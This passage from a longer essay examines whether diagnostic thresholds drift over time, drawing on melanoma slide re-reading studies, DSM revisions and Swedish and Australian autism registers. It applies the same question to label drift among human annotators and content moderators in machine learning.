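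At these rates, a reader of the Boston slides would upgrade six nevi to melanoma and drop 2.7 of the old melanomas, for a total of 14.4 melanoma diagnoses. If the Boston readers kept nearly all the old melanomas, they upgraded about seven nevi, barely more than ordinary inconsistency predicts. Their result is unusual because they dropped so few melanomas. It is also hard to explain by random reversals why most of the nine readers called the same four nevi melanoma, since a 21% reversal rate would produce fewer than one such nevus.

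The comparison is only approximate. A change from severely atypical nevus to melanoma in situ stays within class III, so Elmore and colleagues don't count it as a reversal. *Melanoma arising from partially biopsied moderately dysplastic nevus* cites a study in which pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis of a severely dysplastic nevus only 47% of the time. The true rate of ordinary reversals across the Boston boundary could therefore be well above 21%.

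Elmore and colleagues also compared the first round of readings with the consensus of three experienced dermatopathologists. The experts chose class IV or V for 45% of the 1,936 readings in class III, and a lower class for only 10% of the 1,391 readings in class IV. This looks like the Boston result, with many upgrades and few downgrades, but no time had passed in which drift could occur.

However, about half of the cases in that set were invasive melanomas, compared with about 4% of the pigmented lesions biopsied in a large US health plan. Reweighting the readings to match the health plan reverses the pattern: about 16% of class III readings would move up, and 35% of class IV readings would move down. Both calculations use the same readers and experts, so the mix of cases alone can determine whether a second reading seems to make diagnoses stricter or more lenient.

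Although a specialist hospital receives unusually difficult cases, the Boston slides came from a hospital's files and so probably resembled the health plan's slides more than the test set. If so, ordinary disagreement should have removed melanoma diagnoses more readily than it added them, which would make the lack of downgrades in Boston better evidence of a shift than the simple flipping calculation suggests.

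### A Norwegian comparison with recent slides

*Histopathologic reassessment of melanoma and other melanocytic skin lesions* includes recent slides as a control, which the Boston study lacked. In 2021, three pathologists separately read slides of 102 lesions from 2009 and 94 from 2018–2019, all originally diagnosed at Oslo University Hospital. They saw the slides in random order and did not know the original diagnoses. The recent slides show how often these readers disagreed with diagnoses that were only two or three years old, so any additional upgrading of the 2009 slides might reflect a change in practice.

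The researchers had hoped to include slides from 1999, but the hospital had destroyed most of them to save space.

| Change from the original diagnosis | Slides from 2009 | Slides from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| To any more serious category | 90 of 302 readings (30%) | 54 of 280 readings (19%) |
| To any less serious category | 29 of 302 (10%) | 40 of 280 (14%) |
| From non-melanoma to melanoma | 66 of 144 (46%) | 30 of 131 (23%) |
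| From melanoma to non-melanoma | 6 of 158 (4%) | 13 of 149 (9%) |

All four comparisons are consistent with the boundary for melanoma having moved towards milder lesions between 2009 and 2018–2019. Relative to the 2021 readers, pathologists in 2009 were more reluctant to diagnose melanoma than those in 2018–2019. The imbalance in the Boston set is not a problem here, because each period had roughly equal numbers of melanomas and non-melanomas.

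Within those groups, the 2009 slides did include more nevi with severe atypia, the type that readers most often upgraded to melanoma. If readers had upgraded each type of nevus at the same rate as in the recent slides, they would have called 26% of the 2009 non-melanomas melanoma, compared with 23% of the recent ones. They actually called 46% melanoma, so the difference in mixture explains only a small part of the gap.

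Chance is a more serious concern. The published 95% confidence intervals for upgrading, 24.9–35.2% and 15.1–24.3%, are close but do not overlap. However, the calculation counts three readings of the same slide as independent evidence. Readers of the same difficult slide tend to make similar changes, so the true uncertainty is larger. The difference for severely atypical nevi, 64% against 41%, is based on 26 lesions from 2009 and 19 from the later period.

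The original diagnoses may also have become more reliable. The researchers did not know whether the first pathologists had consulted colleagues, examined more slides or used extra tests. If those practices were more common by 2018, the later diagnoses would have needed fewer corrections. That should have reduced changes in both directions, but downgrades from melanoma became more frequent. This is only weak evidence that the boundary moved, because there were just 6 and 13 such readings.

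Physical ageing of the slides could also explain a changed diagnosis. Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological Diagnosis of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, had to replace slides that faded during their study. Re-readers should not know the old diagnosis, because in the same study three successive readers all chose the same class for 60% of cases when they could see earlier opinions and 50% when they could not.

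The Norwegian researchers concluded only that they could not rule out some change in practice, and described their work as a pilot. Their figures for recent slides also give another prediction for Boston:

| Assumption about reversals | Nevi upgraded, of 29 | Melanomas dropped, of 11 | New count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 5.8 | 2.2 | 14.6 |
| 39% in both groups | 11.3 | 4.3 | 18.0 |
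| Rates from Elmore and colleagues' repeat readings | 6.0 | 2.7 | 14.4 |
| Rates from the Norwegian slides of 2018–2019 | 11.9 | 1.1 | 21.8 |

By the Norwegian standard, ordinary disagreement would produce a count higher than 18. But the Norwegian readers may have had a more inclusive boundary than the laboratory whose slides they judged. The Boston set had no recent slides, so it is impossible to tell whether its nine readers also differed from their own colleagues' everyday diagnoses. The Boston study therefore suggests drift over 20 years, while the Norwegian study provides better-controlled but statistically fragile evidence of drift over about ten.

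### Larger archives and clearer cases

*Temporal change in diagnostic criteria* (van der Esch, Muir and colleagues, 1991), an older and much larger study, found almost no movement between benign and malignant diagnoses. It collected 2,665 lesions from nine countries, diagnosed around 1930, 1955 and 1980. Each centre supplied 50 consecutive nevi and 20 consecutive melanomas from each period. When pathologists read them again, they moved 2.8% of the benign or probably benign lesions to the malignant side and 4.4% of the malignant or probably malignant ones to the benign side.

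Sections from the available tissue also went to one central pathologist, who upgraded 22 of 1,293 benign lesions and downgraded 18 of 551 malignant ones. This raised the number of malignant lesions by four, less than 1%, even though nevi outnumbered melanomas by more than two to one. Van der Esch and colleagues argued that changing criteria could explain at most a small part of the 3–8% annual rise in melanoma. They found much the same results from original slides and freshly cut ones, which makes fading a less likely explanation for large shifts.

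This does not necessarily contradict the later studies. Consecutive nevi are mostly ordinary, so a modest change in the boundary would not alter their diagnosis, whereas every nevus in the Boston set was close to melanoma. The periods also differ. The last slides came from around 1980, and Kittler (2021), in *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, dates the lowering of pathologists' thresholds to roughly the mid-1990s, when dermatoscopy, the examination of skin with a special magnifier, became popular.

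A later review, *Do we need to rethink the diagnoses melanoma in situ* (Semsarian, Ma and colleagues, 2022), searched for studies in which pathologists had read the same slides at different times. It found two with evidence of drift and rated both at high risk of bias. One was the Boston study. In the other, by Hocker and colleagues (2013), two dermatopathologists re-read 1,179 lesions diagnosed in the 1980s as common types of nevi and reclassified 117 (10%) as dysplastic. Of these, 66 were mild, 42 were moderate, 7 were severe and two were excluded.

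Every lesion in that set started in the lowest category, so any disagreement could only make the diagnosis more serious. The readers also applied contemporary criteria, so the result partly reflects a change in the criteria. Only seven lesions (0.6%) were regraded as severe dysplasia, so most of the reclassification was well short of melanoma.

Research since 2024 has focused on disagreement among present-day readers rather than on re-reading old archives. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 German study in which eight experts all agreed on only 53.5% of 792 suspicious lesions, and on just 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas.

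*Interobserver variability in histopathologic diagnosis* (2026) examined second reviews of 1,491 lesions. The second reviewers disagreed with a third of the original diagnoses, and 72% of the disagreements changed a diagnosis from melanoma or uncertain to benign. This shift is in the opposite direction from the one in Boston. The paper acknowledges that its cases came from one institution and that the way doctors referred them may have affected the results. Doctors who suspect an overcall may be more likely to ask for a second opinion. Such studies update the estimate of ordinary inconsistency but do not show whether the boundary has moved since 2012.

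### Why the boundary might have moved

If pathologists do diagnose melanoma more readily than they once did, the most obvious explanation besides rarity is fear of missing a cancer. A missed melanoma can kill a patient and lead to a lawsuit, while mistaking a harmless nevus for melanoma usually leads to a wider excision and an anxious but healthy patient. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* describes this imbalance as a problem in daily work. In the survey by Elmore and colleagues, 69% of the pathologists said that pigmented lesions made them more nervous than other types of pathology. Fear could explain a change only if it had increased over the decades, and none of this evidence shows that it did.

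Pathologists also get lopsided feedback, as fraud reviewers can. An overlooked melanoma may come back as an advanced cancer, but after a complete excision nobody can know whether the lesion would have spread. The patient stays well either way, so an unnecessary diagnosis of melanoma looks the same as a successful treatment.

Specialisation could shift a laboratory's boundary even if no individual pathologist's boundary changed. Greco and colleagues cite research in which dermatopathologists gave more serious diagnoses than general pathologists for the same lesions, as did dermatopathologists who saw more pigmented lesions compared with those who saw fewer. A hospital that replaces generalists with specialists would therefore record more melanomas. Specialisation is unlikely to explain the Boston result, because dermatopathologists made both the old and the new diagnoses there.

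Official criteria also change, and researchers can sometimes measure that effect separately. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* (Elmore, Elder and colleagues, 2018) reclassified the invasive melanoma readings from the 2017 study under a new edition of the US staging manual. The new edition changed the thickness limit for the lowest-risk group and no longer counted dividing cells. Of 1,841 readings in the higher-risk group, 467 (25%) moved down, and of 1,229 in the lower-risk group, 136 (11%) moved up. Nobody re-read the slides, so the new rules accounted for the entire change. The criteria for separating nevus from melanoma are less precise, and pathologists can change how they apply them even when the wording stays the same.

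Today's specialists may also be better at recognising early melanoma, in which case the upgrades would be corrections and would reflect a higher d′ instead of a lower c. Patient outcomes might settle this, but so far they give little support to the idea that the earlier pathologists missed many dangerous lesions. Semsarian and colleagues found three studies covering 127 patients whose severely dysplastic nevi had been incompletely removed or removed with very narrow margins. None developed invasive melanoma at the same site, although follow-up was as short as about six months for some and the studies were at high risk of bias.

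Patient outcomes are a poor standard for checking diagnoses, even of lesions that everyone calls melanoma. Elder cites a group of 161 patients with melanomas that had not begun to grow downward, who all survived for ten years. If neither the agreed melanomas nor the disputed nevi cause deaths, pathologists cannot use survival to decide where the boundary between them belongs.

More biopsies can raise the number of recorded melanomas even if pathologists' judgment stays the same, because doctors find lesions that would previously have gone unnoticed. Greco and colleagues describe Danish records in which diagnoses of melanoma in situ rose by 476% in men and 357% in women between 1999 and 2019. Biopsies also increased substantially, while deaths from melanoma did not change significantly. When pathologists re-read a fixed set of old slides, an increase in biopsies cannot explain any change in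 their verdicts.

But biopsies could still have moved the boundary indirectly. If doctors remove more harmless moles, melanomas become a smaller share of what pathologists see, as blue dots did in the 2018 experiments. The blood-cell experiments give some reason for doubt, since the professionals' definition of an abnormal cell did not widen significantly when abnormal cells became rarer. None of the re-reading studies recorded how common melanoma was in the daily work of the original pathologists or the later readers, so they cannot test whether rarity contributed.

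## Written criteria and applied thresholds in psychiatric diagnosis

It is easier in psychiatry than in pathology to tell whether diagnoses changed because the criteria changed or because clinicians applied the same criteria differently. The criteria that separate a mole from a melanoma leave a lot to the pathologist's judgment. In psychiatry, the American Psychiatric Association lists the symptoms each diagnosis requires in the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) and revises the manual on known dates. Researchers can apply two editions to the same people to measure how much the criteria changed. Registers of autism diagnoses show how clinicians diagnosed autism while the criteria stayed the same.

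### Outward and downward creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam uses the term "concept creep" for the gradual broadening of ideas about harm and disorder. *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder* (Haslam, 2016) distinguishes two directions in which a concept can expand. It expands outward, or horizontally, when it takes in a new kind of case, as when people start using "refugee" for those who flee natural disasters as well as those who flee wars. It expands downward, or vertically, when it takes in milder cases of a kind it already covered. For example, a diagnosis has expanded downward if it once required three symptoms from a list of five and now requires two.

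Successive editions of the DSM have added new disorders and loosened the criteria for existing ones. The third edition, in 1980, added social phobia, which brought extreme shyness into psychiatry. It also introduced post-traumatic stress disorder and required an event "outside the range of usual human experience". The 1987 revision also accepted threats to a person's relatives or friends, and the 1994 edition loosened the requirement again. In 2013 the fifth edition dropped a rule that had kept people from being diagnosed with depression in the first two months after a bereavement.

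The number of diagnoses is a poor measure of either kind of creep. It grew from 106 in the first edition of the DSM to more than 300 by the revised fourth, but part of that growth came from splitting existing diagnoses. For example, the second edition divided the single diagnosis of "sexual deviation" into eight, which did not necessarily extend diagnosis to anyone new.

Measuring where a reviewer draws the line on a scale of severity can only show downward creep. The line moves down the scale if moderators start to confirm dark jokes as threats, but the measurement may miss a change if they also start to confirm posts that reveal someone's home address, because the scale may not include that kind of message.

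### One group of people, two editions

Haslam concluded in 2016 that the concept of mental disorder had expanded outward to new kinds of conditions and downward to milder ones. *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM* (Fabiano and Haslam, 2020) systematically tested for the downward trend and did not find it in general. It drew on 123 studies in which researchers had diagnosed one group of people under two successive editions. These studies supplied 476 risk ratios, each of which divides the rate of a diagnosis under the later edition by the rate under the earlier one. If 10% of a group qualify under the earlier edition and 15% under the later, the ratio is 1.5, which indicates inflation. Reversing the percentages gives a ratio of 0.67, which indicates deflation.

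The average ratio was 1.0. In an article for The Conversation, the two researchers give averages of 1.11 for the 1987 revision, 0.95 for the 1994 edition and 1.01 for the 2013 edition, none of them reliably different from 1.0. The 2013 figure is the most surprising, because critics had attacked that edition most fiercely. Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led work on the previous edition, had accused it of "diagnostic hyperinflation".

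Some individual diagnoses did change. Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and autism widened in the 1987 revision, and generalised anxiety disorder and several eating disorders widened in 2013. A similar number of diagnoses narrowed, including autism in 2013, after its earlier widening.

The manual can label more or fewer people than before even if the average ratio across disorders is 1.0. If diagnoses of a common disorder rise by a tenth and those of a rare one fall by a tenth, the average stays at about 1.0 but the total number of diagnoses rises. The result also depends on who was in the studies. The researchers' example of a typical study diagnoses schizophrenia in hospital inpatients, few of whom may be near the lower edge of the category, where a looser rule would make a difference. A study that recruits only people already diagnosed under the old edition can record those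 who lose the diagnosis but not those who gain it.

The comparison also leaves out new disorders, since they have no earlier rate to divide by. Fabiano and Haslam accept that outward creep "has surely occurred". Haslam's 2016 article had also counted some new diagnoses, such as mild neurocognitive disorder (which it calls "dementia lite"), as downward creep, because they were milder versions of existing ones. The two publications therefore conflict less than they seem to, but the later one is much better evidence on whether revisions generally loosen the criteria for existing disorders.

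### Why the comparison measures only the text

Each study holds almost everything except the criteria constant. Researchers apply both editions to the same people, with the same symptoms, on the same occasion, and they bring the same habits to each edition. The ratio therefore isolates the effect of the written criteria and does not capture changes in the researchers' habits.

Suppose that in 1994 clinicians found a disorder in 10% of their patients. By 2013 they interpret words such as "marked" and "persistent" more generously, and would find it in 15% under the same criteria. A 2013 study that applies both the 1994 and 2013 editions to one group may find the disorder in 15% under each. The ratio would then be 1.0, even though the diagnosis has become 50% more common. Pinterest's method of relabelling a fixed set of items under a new policy similarly isolates the effect of changing the written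 policy but misses changes in how reviewers interpret it.

Everyday practice leaves plenty of room for such habits. Taylor, Eapen and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnostic evaluation for autism spectrum disorder*, surveyed 173 Australian health professionals who took part in autism diagnosis. Only about half of those who answered the question about the standard observation test used it. Some worked in teams and others decided alone. The respondents volunteered, so they may have been more careful than their colleagues.

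Clinicians can also decide on a label before they go through the criteria. In *Diagnositic labelling of autism spectrum disorders in NSW*, clinicians in New South Wales gave each of 348 children a label and then filled in the manual's criteria for the same child. The label and the criteria agreed in 97% of cases for "autism" and less often for other labels. The high agreement for autism is reassuring, but a clinician who has just written "autism" on a form may be inclined to tick the boxes that support it.

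### Level symptoms and rising diagnoses in Sweden

*Autism phenotype versus registered diagnosis in Swedish children* (Lundström, Reichenberg and colleagues, 2015) compared trends in autism diagnoses and symptoms. The diagnoses came from the national patient register and covered all 1,078,975 children born in Sweden from 1993 to 2002. The symptoms came from telephone interviews with the parents of 19,993 twins born in the same years. Parents were asked about the behaviour on which the diagnostic criteria rest, whether or not their child had a diagnosis. Registered diagnoses rose steadily, while the share of twins with the symptoms showed no trend.

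*Large Swedish study casts doubt on autism 'epidemic'* (Nuwer, 2015) reports that registered diagnoses rose from 1 child in 435 to 1 in 200, while the symptom profile stayed at about 1 in 105. The number of diagnoses therefore rose from about a quarter to about half the number of children with the profile. This makes a real rise in autism an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that clinicians had lowered their threshold. The same trends would have appeared if clinicians had kept their threshold and found more of the children they used to miss.

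The symptoms of the diagnosed children help to separate these possibilities. In *Secular changes in the symptom level of clinically diagnosed autism*, Arvidsson, Gillberg and colleagues (2018) linked interviews with the parents of 28,118 nine-year-old twins to the register, which held autism diagnoses for 271 of the twins. Among children diagnosed before 13, the average symptom score fell by 30% from the 1992 to the 2002 birth cohort. The score fell by 50% from 2004 to 2014 among those diagnosed between the ages of 7 and 12, but did not fall among those diagnosed before 7.

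The average score of diagnosed children can fall even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a diagnosis requires a score of 10, and clinicians find nearly all the children who score 20 but few of those who score 12. If they diagnose 90 children who score 20 and 10 who score 12, the average is 19.2. If they later diagnose 90 of each, it drops to 16. The average could not halve in this example, because nobody who scores below 10 gets a diagnosis. The 50% fall among older children is therefore hard to explain by better detection alone, unless the earlier cases were very far above the threshold. The lowest scores among diagnosed children would be better evidence of a change in threshold than the average.

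Parents also judge symptoms, and their standards could have shifted. But growing awareness of autism would probably have led them to report more symptoms, which would have hidden part of the fall in scores. Earlier or better help might also have reduced children's symptoms before the interview. If so, scores should have fallen most among children diagnosed before 7, who had usually had the most time to benefit, but scores in that group did not fall.

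The gap between symptoms and diagnoses has continued into adulthood. *ASD and ADHD symptoms in 18-year-olds* (2025) found no increase in parent-reported autism symptoms among twins born from 1993 to 2001, either on average or among the highest scorers. Spyrou reports in *Study questions links between rising diagnoses of autism, ADHD and actual symptoms* that the researchers suggest stress and academic demands may have led people to see the same behaviour as more disabling. A diagnosis requires impairment as well as symptoms, so if school has become harder for children with mild symptoms, a clinician could correctly diagnose a child whom an equally strict colleague would not have diagnosed 20 years earlier.

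### A change in who has the diagnosis

A larger Swedish study, *The proportion of intellectual disability in autism spectrum disorder over two decades* (Salkić, Tideman and colleagues, 2026), identified 81,286 people who received an autism diagnosis between 2001 and 2020. Over that period, the share who also had an intellectual disability fell from 55.8% to 6.7%. An increase in adults among the newly diagnosed could explain some of this, but the share also fell steeply among children. It fell from 56.2% to 8.8% among those diagnosed before age 13 and from 68.3% to 15.2% among those diagnosed before age 7, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Diagnoses surge as Intellectual Disability becomes less common among those diagnosed*.

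Clinicians continued to diagnose intellectual disability. *Changes in the prevalence of intellectual disability among 10-year-old children in Sweden* reports that the share of children with that diagnosis by age 10 rose from 0.64% in 2011 to 1.00% in 2021. *Epidemiology of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, a review of prevalence studies, reports that autism with intellectual disability rose from 2.8 to 3.4 per 1,000 children in Stockholm between 2001 and 2011, while autism without it rose from 1.4 to 11.0. The share of autistic children with intellectual disability fell from 67% to 24% because the number without it grew much faster.

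This is strong evidence that the diagnosed population has changed. It is weaker evidence about the threshold for autism itself, because a child of average intelligence can have severe autistic symptoms.

### Milder cases under an unchanged rule

The register of new autism diagnoses in Western Australia comes closer to measuring the applied boundary. Clinicians there rated each child's severity on each of the manual's 12 criteria for autistic disorder, whereas most countries would record only whether the child met them. Whitehouse, Cooper and colleagues (2017) analysed 1,252 new cases from 2000 to 2006, when the criteria did not change, in *Evidence of a reduction over time in the behavioral severity*.

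The share of new autism cases with an "extreme" rating on three or more criteria fell from 16.0% to 1.6%, while the share with no extreme rating rose from 58.5% to 86.6%. This shift happened even though a child had to meet at least six of the 12 criteria and three professionals had to assess the child independently, according to The Kids Research Institute Australia's *Study sheds new light on the 'autism epidemic' mystery*.

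The share of children who met a given criterion fell significantly for only two of the 12. Most new cases were still meeting the criteria, but less severely. This would happen if clinicians had become more willing to count mild behaviour as meeting a criterion, and a rule that counts criteria can magnify such a change. Suppose a clinician has a 40% chance of accepting each of the 12 criteria for a borderline child, and the judgments are independent. The child has a 33% chance of meeting the six needed for a diagnosis. If the chance for each criterion rises to 50%, the chance of a diagnosis rises to 61%. In practice, judgments about the same child are related, which would weaken the effect, but a written checklist does not fix the boundary if each item needs interpretation.

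The ratings are open to doubt because they came from diagnosing clinicians, whose idea of "extreme" might also have changed. But if the clinicians had been comparing children with recent cases, the growing number of mild cases should have made severe ones look more extreme, whereas extreme ratings became rarer. Andrew Whitehouse, who led the study, was struck that the shift came years after the last change to the manual. In *New autism diagnoses shifting toward mild end of spectrum* (Zeliadt, 2017), he calls clinicians' interpretation of the criteria "a living and evolving thing".

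### Criteria, recognition, support and referral

Wider official criteria explain part of the long rise in autism diagnoses, but not all of it. They mattered in the 1980s and 1990s. *Autism spectrum disorders in young children* (2009) reports that diagnoses in Western Australia rose from 8 per 10,000 children born in 1983 to 46 per 10,000 born in 1999, and that the increase appeared to coincide with changes in the criteria and with new funding and services. But the 2000–2006 ratings changed with no revision of the criteria to explain it. *The increase in autism prevalence* (Lundström, 2017) likewise notes that prevalence rose in the mid-2000s while the diagnostic manuals stayed the same.

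Experts disagree about whether the 2013 edition lowered the threshold for diagnosis. Salkić and colleagues credit changed criteria with broadening the diagnosis during their study period, and Frith (2026), in *Autism spectrum disorder*, also says that edition lowered the threshold further. The new criteria allowed clinicians to count past symptoms and symptoms that a person had learned to mask. Yet when researchers applied the old and new criteria to the same people, fewer qualified under the new. Both views could be right if the comparisons included few of the adults to whom the clause on masking applies. Frith argues more broadly that the core criteria have lasted remarkably well and that subtle changes in how people interpret them have lowered the threshold.

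There is good evidence that clinicians now recognize autism cases they used to miss, especially in girls. BMJ Group's *Study raises questions around why female individuals are diagnosed later than males* describes a study of 2.7 million people born in Sweden from 1985 to 2022. Boys were more likely to be diagnosed in childhood, but girls caught up during adolescence, and by age 20 the ratio was close to one to one. If these young women had autism all along, clinicians had overlooked them for years. Frith doubts this explanation because better recognition should also have produced many more diagnoses among young girls, which Frith says has not happened.

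Better recognition can explain a rise in diagnoses only up to a point, since clinicians can't find more missed cases than exist. *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010* (Sadik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 4% of people aged 16 to 20 in both the UK and Sweden had an autism diagnosis by the end of the study. Population surveys put the share with autistic features at about 1%. That figure depends on the cut-off chosen for the surveys, and a lower one would raise it. Still, diagnoses at four times the survey rate suggest that clinicians now apply a wider definition than researchers do.

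When support depends on a diagnosis, clinicians have a reason to widen the category knowingly. Taylor and colleagues explain that in Australia, funding for early intervention depended on a formal diagnosis before the age of seven. In *What is happening to autism diagnoses*, the psychiatrist Nylander (2020) writes that people in Sweden without an intellectual disability "virtually need an autism diagnosis" to get help under the country's disability law. Lundström cites an Australian survey in which about 20% of clinicians said they had diagnosed autism in people who fell short of the threshold, in some cases to secure support for them. Because these clinicians knowingly departed from the threshold, their decisions are not boundary drift in the strict sense, though they would look the same in a register. A moderator might similarly confirm a doubtful flag because only confirmed flags lead to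 someone checking on the user.

The last explanation is that different people are being referred. If more people with mild symptoms come for assessment, a clinician with a fixed boundary will make more diagnoses, and milder ones. The medical histories that Sadik and colleagues collected show how much the people who receive an autism diagnosis have changed. The researchers compared newly diagnosed UK adults with adults who had no autism diagnosis, matched by age, sex and medical practice.

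| Condition already on record | Newly diagnosed adults, 2010 | Newly diagnosed adults, 2023 | Comparison group, 2010 | Comparison group, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | 10% | 4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Anxiety | 28.7% | 58.3% | 8.2% | 21.9% |

Epilepsy became less common among adults newly diagnosed with autism but barely changed in the comparison group, so the decline must reflect a change in who was being diagnosed. The rise in anxiety is partly a general trend, since newly diagnosed adults were 3.5 times as likely as others to have a record of anxiety in 2010 and 2.7 times as likely in 2023. Sadik and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether clinicians have learned to recognise subtler autism or now mistake other conditions for it.

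These records also cannot rule out referral as an explanation. Researchers would need to know about the people whom clinicians assessed but did not diagnose, and registers of diagnoses leave them out. Checking the register against clinics does not help much either. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that Swedish register diagnoses agreed with those in medical settings 96% of the time. This shows that the register records clinicians' decisions accurately, but not whether the clinicians' boundary for diagnosis has moved.

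The Australian ratings and the symptom scores of older Swedish children make it likely that clinicians came to apply the same words to milder cases. It is not known how much of this happened because individual clinicians changed their minds and how much because different patients came to see them.

### Why rarity is a poor explanation

Autism diagnoses became more common throughout the period when the category seems to have widened, and in Stockholm even autism with intellectual disability rose slightly. If clinicians had responded to prevalence as people did in the dot experiments, they should have become stricter.

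A version of the rarity explanation could still apply in the clinic. If mild referrals grew faster than severe ones, a clinician would have seen a smaller share of severe cases each year, even while diagnosing more people. This remains possible because nobody has published the mix of cases these clinicians assessed, but the slow pace of the work makes it less likely. In the survey by Taylor and colleagues, an assessment typically took two sessions, with a median length of 90 minutes, so any carry-over from the previous case had far longer to fade than in the dot task.

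The autism records therefore show that a category can widen under a stable rule for reasons that have little to do with prevalence. When reviewers of flagged cases begin confirming milder ones, a change in the queue is only one possible cause. The reviewers may also have learned more about the subject or come to care more about the consequences of confirming a flag.

### When widening is a correction

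There are good reasons to think the old boundary for autism was too narrow, and if it was, widening it was not a fault. Frith, who began research in the field in 1966, recalls that clinicians then saw only children with intellectual disabilities, and that many of them thought the criteria were unfair to marginal cases. Nylander describes adult psychiatric services in the early 1990s that did not deal with autism at all. Many adults had not been diagnosed as children, and some sought a diagnosis as soon as they learned that they might be autistic.

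Some of the people left out had received other labels. Whitehouse says that children with milder behaviour would once have been diagnosed with a condition such as language impairment, or with nothing, and warns against concluding that they do not have autism. The patient advocate Anne Cary similarly says that women may be diagnosed with a mood or personality disorder while they wait for the right diagnosis. Salkić and colleagues also deny that their figures show over-diagnosis, and argue that the concept of autism has changed.

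The wider category also has drawbacks. Nylander reports that many adults have asked to be "undiagnosed" after a mistaken label caused them problems, and worries that the diagnosis will lose its meaning for those who need the most help. Frith adds that a false diagnosis can become self-fulfilling and is hard to reverse.

Symptom counts can't settle this argument, because both sides agree that many of the newly diagnosed have milder or different symptoms. Autism also has no biological marker against which to check a diagnosis. The best available test is whether people diagnosed only because the boundary widened resemble earlier cases in some respect that clinicians did not use to make the diagnosis. Frith cites genetic research by Zhang and colleagues in which people diagnosed early had more of the genetic markers linked to social and repetitive behaviour, while the genetic profile of those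 diagnosed later was more closely related to ADHD, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Frith takes this as a sign that some of the later group may have a different condition.

But age at diagnosis only roughly indicates whether someone would have been diagnosed under the old boundary, and a shared cause is not the only reason to group people together. If the purpose of the diagnosis is to decide who gets support, it matters more whether the newly included people need that support and benefit from it. Frith notes that people diagnosed as adolescents or adults often describe the effects as overwhelmingly positive, because the diagnosis explains lifelong struggles and relieves them of self-blame. This is evidence that the diagnosis helps them, though a different label might have helped just as much.

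## Changing labels in machine learning practice

Engineers who run classifiers expect the link between items and labels to change over time. They usually assume that the world has changed and that the labels are correct. A smaller body of research has studied the labellers and found that how they apply labels also changes.

### What engineers mean by drift

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, defines concept drift as a change in the joint probability of X and Y from one time to the next:

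P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, Y)

X stands for an item's features, such as the words in a message, and Y for its label. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) divides such changes into three kinds:

| Term | What changes | Example on a messaging platform |
|---|---|---|
| Real concept drift | The chance that an item with given features belongs to the category | A harmless emoji becomes a code for a threat |
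| Covariate drift, or virtual drift | The features of the items, while their link to the label stays the same | Users start to write longer messages |
| Label shift | The share of items in each class | Threats become more common |

Authors use these terms differently. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) uses "label drift" for a change in class frequencies, which is listed in the table as label shift. Here, label drift means a change over time in the label the same item would receive.

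Standard examples of concept drift involve changes outside the labeller. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) mentions sensors that meet new causes of pollution, and health monitors whose wearers grow older or change their habits. *Learning under Concept Drift* traces some changes to hidden variables that nobody can measure directly. A reviewer's concept boundary would fit that description, so the definition does not exclude labellers. But in the usual test of these systems, the model makes a prediction and then receives the true label. That is reasonable when a later event supplies the label, but less so when the label is a moderator's judgment.

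The formula that Dobi and colleagues use for measured prevalence applies here too. If reviewers confirm more of the messages that share certain features, either more of those messages are threats or the reviewers have become more willing to confirm them. A classifier trained only on the verdicts cannot separate these two causes.

A system that monitors the classifier's error rate has the same difficulty. When the reviewers' criterion moved from 0 to −0.5 in the earlier example, a classifier that had matched their old verdicts perfectly would seem to get 144 of 1,000 messages wrong. An engineer might conclude that the world had changed and retrain the classifier. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* describes a similar problem with corrupted input data, where adapting the model is "an error rather than a repair". Restoring an earlier model would not be enough to fix drifting labels, because the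 reviewers would still apply their new boundary.

*A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* says that earlier work has not adequately addressed what it calls manual labelling drift. It recommends quality control to catch annotators whose performance declines, for example by tracking their clicks and scrolling. But carelessness and shifts in a reviewer's concept boundaries can each occur without the other.

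*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses labels from 2,571 crowd workers, who each sorted 200 simple images into ten classes. It identifies 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. These workers became less reliable, but that is only weak evidence about whether their idea of any class had changed.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled tweets. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and the annotators increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The repetition effect in Wilson's model could explain these runs, but so could batches with more tweets of one kind. Speed seemed to do little harm, since the annotators spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed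 about.

### People who refine a concept as they label

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, gave the name "concept evolution" to changes in a labeller's own idea of a category. Someone who starts labelling web pages as "about travel" may not have decided whether a restaurant review counts. The first few restaurant reviews force a decision, and earlier labels may be inconsistent with it.

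*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes an experiment in which nine machine-learning experts labeled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, the experts gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, so a typical expert changed about 37 labels. For six of the nine, significantly more labels changed in one direction than in the other.

The imbalance in the direction of changes matters more than their number. An expert who is merely inconsistent should move about as many pages into a category as out of it, because nothing distinguishes the first session from the second. If the only labels were "yes" and "no", an expert who changed 37 of them would need to make at least 25 changes in the same direction for the imbalance to be statistically significant. Fewer than one expert in nine should reach that threshold by chance.

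The pages were the same both times, so changes in the pages cannot explain the result. But the test detects widening and narrowing alike, and two sessions are too few to tell whether the experts' concepts changed gradually or only differed between the two days.

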